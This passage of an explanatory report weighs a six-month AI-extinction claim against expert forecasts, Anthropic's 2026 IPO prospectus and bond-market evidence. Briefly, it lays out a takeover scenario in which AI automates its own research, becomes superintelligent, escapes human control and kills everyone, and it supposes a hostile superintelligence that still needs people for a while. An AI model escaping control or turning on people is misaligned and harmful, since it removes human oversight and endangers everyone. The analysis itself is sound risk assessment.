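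Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who appeared on the same podcast, is less worried about the next few years. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI improving AI, produces systems better than any human expert before 2029. Spread evenly, that is about a 5% chance in any six months that such systems arrive, whether or not they would kill anyone. His median date for full automation is 2040. So opinion differs widely among people who work at frontier labs.

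*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first claim but only moderately support the second. The second depends on a feedback loop in which better models do more research work, that work produces more progress, and the progress produces better models. More research work might not produce more progress, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a million brilliant AI researchers would still have to wait for results if there were not enough chips. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which Davidson takes as evidence against the strongest version of this objection, but he still calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

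Even superintelligence would not necessarily cause extinction. Its makers might succeed in aligning it, or it might treat people well anyway. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether it would treat people well. A hostile superintelligence might still need people for a while to run power stations and make chips. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI controlling robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which suggests that much physical work will still depend on people.

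For the claim to come true by April, AI would have to automate its own research, improve until it was superintelligent, escape human control and kill everyone, all within a few months. If each of these four steps were equally likely given the ones before it, each would need a probability of more than 84% for all four to be more likely than not. No forecaster mentioned above is that confident that even the first step will happen by April.

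Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, comes closest to the dinner guest's claim. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it happens that quickly it is "likely to cause everyone to die". But he immediately adds that governments could stop the labs, the labs could stop themselves, the estimates could be wrong, or progress could hit a bottleneck. He also allows that it might go well. This is about as frightening as serious published commentary on AI gets, but the outcome he fears depends on self-improvement arriving that quickly and then going badly. The dinner remark, as Shaughnessy retold it, included neither condition.

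### Other ways to read the remark

Arrington first thought the researcher might have been joking, and that is still quite possible. Coxon insists that the fear at Anthropic is genuine, but people who are really afraid of something often joke about it. RuntimeWire's account does not settle whether the researcher was joking.

The researcher may also have seriously meant six months as a personal view, then attributed it to colleagues who share the fear but not the date. The public statements fit this explanation well, since several people at Anthropic have said that extinction is a real possibility in the next few years, but none of them has publicly given six months.

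The remark may instead have meant that within six months humans would lose control of AI, or AI would take over AI research. That reading would be much closer to forecasts published a month later, one of which gave an estimate of February 2027, within the six months. The quoted words allow it because they do not mention death. But nothing else in the account supports it, and "my last six months" would be an odd way to describe a change in who runs the research.

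The six-month claim would make more sense if it were about the end of a career rather than the end of the world. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A researcher there could easily believe that the job, at least in its present form, had six months left, and most colleagues might well agree. But Arrington would have had much less reason to ask whether a prediction about jobs was a joke.

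## Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 and what prices reveal

Six weeks after the podcast, investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares, although the company had warned them that AI might endanger humanity. The purchase is very weak evidence that they disbelieved the warning, because cash and bonds would also be worthless after human extinction. Interest rates are better evidence, and they suggest that investors as a whole did not expect the world to end within six months.

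### The sale

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News, which cited the company's pricing notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the total at $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, and the price went as high as $114.99. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), it was back near $97 about half an hour after the first trade. It closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price of $83 and 13% below the opening price.

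News outlets disagreed about the company's value. Bhuiyan (2026) gave $1.3 trillion at the close in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. But CBS News reported that the company was worth more than $2 trillion at the day's high, which implies about $1.7 trillion at the close. The lower figure probably leaves out shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' options. Either way, the public bought only about 6% or 7% of the company.

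In September Anthropic had reportedly considered raising $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, so it got less than it had hoped for. The main US share indexes were at record highs on 6 October but fell to seven-month lows on the day of the debut because of worries about AI's prospects, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3% that day.

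*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) lists investors' worries. AI companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, although Nvidia soon reinstated him. Politicians who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. These are ordinary reasons to sell shares, and investors could act on them without believing that AI will kill anyone.

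### What buyers could read in the prospectus

Anthropic had made its prospectus public on 26 October as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares in the United States. The sentence about existential risk is more guarded than the headlines about it. Direct Message News quotes Anthropic as saying that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders such as researchers and regulators. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

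Anthropic thus reports what some people fear and avoids giving its own opinion. The first half of the sentence is still useful for checking the dinner story, because it confirms in a legal document that people inside the company have raised the possibility of existential catastrophe. It doesn't specify how many people did so, how likely they think the catastrophe is, or when it might happen.

Commentators disagreed about how much warning the filing gave. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, and considered them the wildest in the history of IPOs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the filing was trying to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. These views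 are compatible, because a very long risk section can still devote little space to extinction.

The accounts also gave buyers ordinary financial reasons to worry. Anthropic had revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, but it lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion in losses to an accounting rule. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the amount it owed noteholders, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it had paid out no cash.

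Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, while Tangermann thinks it is "nowhere near profitable". The cash flow is reassuring for now, but the company's spending commitments are a bigger problem. Before the IPO, it had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Even with the IPO proceeds, it could pay for only a little over a quarter of that. The rest has to come from future revenue or investors, so anything that slows revenue is a serious danger to the shares.

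### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They wrote that Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also accused it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

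The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, organised the statement. The group wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" the coalition. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote more directly in the group's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the effort. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement.

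The signatories include people with opposing views on AI. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, also signed. Verdon is a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The two can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical, but they can't agree on the chance of extinction, so their signatures don't show how likely it is. Arrington could also have agreed with the sentence about self-serving regulation.

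The accusation of racing has support in the prospectus. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Buyers of the shares were therefore paying for the process that Coxon had resigned over. Amodei responded when he rang the opening bell the next day, saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe.

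### Why a share price says little about extinction

The people who paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares may still have believed its warning. Believing it gave them no reason to buy something else, as a small example shows.

Suppose an investor has $100 and can put it into Anthropic shares or a government bond for a year. If nothing terrible happens, the shares will be worth $115 on average and the bond $104. The table compares a 10% chance that everybody dies with a 10% chance that a new law halves the value of the shares. The numbers are invented.

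| | Average value of shares | Average value of bond | Advantage of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | $115.00 | $104.00 | 10.6% |
| 10% chance of extinction | $103.50 | $93.60 | 10.6% |
| 10% chance of the law | $109.25 | $104.00 | 5.0% |

A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of the shares and the bond by a tenth each, so their relative appeal doesn't change. Cash does no better, since the $100 would be worth $90 on average. These comparisons hold at any probability below 100%. Even someone who believed the dinner guest's six-month deadline but hoped to be wrong would have no reason to sell the shares and hold bonds.

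The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi derive a general version of this result. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), a study they first released in 2025, they start from the standard formula for the price V of an asset that makes a single payment Y on a future date:

V = E[M × Y]

E stands for the average over all possible futures, and M for how much investors value an extra dollar in each of them. After extinction nobody values a dollar, so M is zero, and those futures add nothing to any asset's price. If P is the probability of extinction, every price contains the same factor, 1 − P. Dividing one price by another cancels this factor, so the ratio depends only on what investors expect if they survive.

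However, the result applies only to assets that pay out on the same date. Most of Anthropic's profits, if they come, are years away, so a frightened investor might reasonably prefer to have money next month or spend it now. That preference would lower the price of both the shares and a bond that pays out in the same year as those profits.

The simple example also treats extinction as unrelated to Anthropic's success, but the two may well go together. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of becoming extremely powerful, which would make a share worth $200, and a 50% chance of disappointing, which would make it worth $50. The share is then worth $125 on average, compared with $100 in cash. If half of the futures with powerful AI end in extinction, the averages for the share and the cash both drop to $75. The share loses its whole advantage because extinction happens only in futures where it would otherwise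 have been worth $200.

So fear of extinction could in principle lower Anthropic's price, but somebody who saw the price fall could not tell whether the cause was that fear or a belief that AI would make less money. Growing worry about AI could also push the price up, because people who expect AI to make them poorer may buy AI shares as insurance. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this idea to the economist Andrew Chen.

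Some buyers on 19 November surely thought the warning was nonsense, many had probably not considered it, and others may have agreed with it completely. The closing price of $97.17 is compatible with all three.

### Regulation and slowdowns

The law in the table differs from extinction because investors would live through it and lose money. A 10% chance of the law halves the advantage of the shares, while a 10% chance of extinction leaves it unchanged. A warning about extinction can therefore move AI shares even if no investor believes it, as long as investors think that politicians believe it and will act.

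Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models may improve too quickly for adequate safety measures, raising the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Shareholders can estimate the cost of all three. Ortutay (2026) quotes the warning in an Associated Press report, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

Political pressure was also growing before the debut. The Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they entered the public markets. Three days before trading began, Bernie Sanders again called for a pause in advanced AI development. David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump who wants faster AI development, had said after Coxon's resignation that the IPO "must be paused" until someone investigated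 the claims.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on 30 November on news of the six-week training delay. This seems to contradict all of the above, because if investors fear a slowdown, they should have sold.

One explanation is that the slowdown was small and partly known already. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had reported on 19 November that the prospectus disclosed a training delay of more than a month to protect a model's weights from theft. Buyers also knew from the prospectus that safety measures might affect revenue growth.

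The essay that announced the delay could also have reassured investors in other ways. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay. This could have reassured investors who had worried since September that he might really stop. He also asked for rules that would apply to Anthropic's competitors. These explanations are guesses about a single day's trading, but they fit better than the idea that investors welcomed a lower risk of extinction, because by the argument above a lower risk should have raised the value of bonds as well.

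### What interest rates would show

Whether people save or spend is better evidence of whether they fear extinction than which investments they choose, because every investment would lose its value in an extinction. Someone who expects to die soon has little reason to save for retirement and a good reason to spend the money now. If many people think this way, fewer of them lend, and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

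Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, built this idea into a test of what markets believe about AI. It uses real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A simple version of the model has three parts:

r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is ordinary impatience, the preference for having things sooner. In the middle term, g is the yearly growth people expect in their spending. People who expect to be richer later need less encouragement to borrow now, and γ measures how strongly this affects them. The last term, h, is the yearly risk of extinction.

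To find h, imagine lending $100 for six months when there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive at the end. A lender would need to get back $200, on top of normal interest, for the loan to be worth making. In general, if the risk is P over T years, the extra interest per year is

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm and interest compounds continuously. For a 10% risk over ten years, −ln(0.9) is 0.105, and dividing by 10 gives about 1 percentage point a year. For a 50% risk within six months, −ln(0.5) is 0.693, and dividing by half a year gives about 139 percentage points.

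The effect on a longer loan depends on what happens after the six months. If humanity survives them and is then safe, a ten-year lender can spread the extra interest over the whole decade.

| Risk of extinction | Added to the yearly rate on a six-month loan | Added to the yearly rate on a ten-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years, spread evenly | 1.05 points | 1.05 points |
| 50% within six months, then none | 139 points | 6.9 points |

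In 2025 the US government paid a real rate of roughly 2% on ten-year bonds. If bond investors had shared the dinner guest's apparent view, that rate would have risen to about 9%, and the rate on a six-month loan to the government would have been well over 100% a year. Real rates in late 2026 were far below these levels. Government bond yields were falling on 21 September, less than two weeks after Coxon's thread.

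Hubinger's estimate is much harder to rule out, because its lower bound of 10% would add only about 1 percentage point to the real interest rate. Half a percentage point of extra economic growth would have the same effect if γ is 2, a common assumption. So nobody can tell from a real rate of 2% or 3% how much of it, if any, comes from fear of AI.

### Can the bond market be wrong?

In the essay that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, although the prospect of AI that causes explosive growth or threatens extinction should have raised them. They reasoned that investors might be right that such AI was decades away, or might be badly underestimating how soon it would come.

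The second possibility matters here because an Anthropic researcher may know things that bond investors don't. Normally, people with better information trade on it, and their trades move the price. A person who is certain of doom can borrow money and spend it, but their credit limit is too small for this to visibly move a market worth trillions of dollars. Professional investors could bet that interest rates will rise, but they profit only if other people become frightened early enough for them to enjoy the winnings, and six months leaves very little time for that. Low rates are therefore good evidence of what most investors expect, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

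Frightened people also might not stop saving. Many might carry on out of habit, or plan for survival because that is the only case in which their savings matter. The evidence for the model mostly concerns its other prediction, that expected growth raises interest rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Chow and colleagues compared many countries and found higher medium-term real rates where people expected faster growth, and where growth turned out to be faster. There is no similar set of countries where people expected to die, so the prediction about fear and saving lacks comparable evidence.

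Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also disputes the claim that expected growth raises interest rates, because economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can give people more of what they already buy, or it can give them new things. Someone who expects wonderful new medicines in 2035 might save more to afford them, which would lower interest rates. Uncertainty about future income can also lower rates, because it leads people to save. A worker who sees a small chance of extinction and a large chance of unemployment might save more overall.

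High interest rates would also have more than one possible explanation. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca models households that compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives. In his model, this competition alone pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. If rates did reach 9%, economists would still have to work out whether investors feared dying or having less wealth than others when the technology arrived.

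These objections make a 10% risk over a decade hard to detect, but they do not account for a gap of 139 percentage points.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi asked how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI, rather than whether rates are high or low. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured the yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at the current price. They looked at ordinary bonds and at bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The yields on the second kind directly measure real rates.

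Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and repeated the calculation. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found a statistically significant result for a window of 15 trading days on each side (p = 0.039) but not for the 30-day window (p = 0.132).

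They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved later around 13 of the releases and earlier around the other 17. The drop in yields was concentrated around those 17 and was significant in both windows (p = 0.007 and p = 0.040). An earlier version of the study, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields, so the pattern held when another year was added, though the two samples overlap.

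Growing fear of extinction should have the opposite effect. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the fall in probability adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of almost 3% when ChatGPT appeared, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

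Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI makes the US government a safer borrower, since faster growth would bring in more tax. Yields would then fall because investors were more optimistic. If this was right, the price of insurance against a US default should have dropped, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change. Another explanation is that AI enriches people who are already wealthy, and they save much of what they gain, which pushes interest rates down.

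In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fall when a lab releases a closed model, which customers can use only through the company, but rise when a lab releases an open-weight one. The rise could mean that investors expect either more growth or more danger from open models. Yields alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because both expectations push yields up.

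Share prices were even less informative. Andrews and Farboodi applied the same method to the S&P 500 and to Nvidia, whose chips most of the labs use, and found that both mostly moved no differently than they did around random dates.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, look at company spending rather than market prices. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about double that. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so their managers must see a real chance of an enormous boom. The spending is strong evidence that they take powerful AI seriously. It is no better evidence about extinction than Anthropic's share price is, because a company also plans for the futures in which it still has customers.

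Andrews and Farboodi's data end in December 2025, before Coxon's thread, the draft prospectus and the debut. Repeating the study for 8 September 2026 would not help much, because their method averages over many dates and this would be only one. Talk of a Federal Reserve rate rise that week would also have pushed yields in the same direction as fear of extinction.
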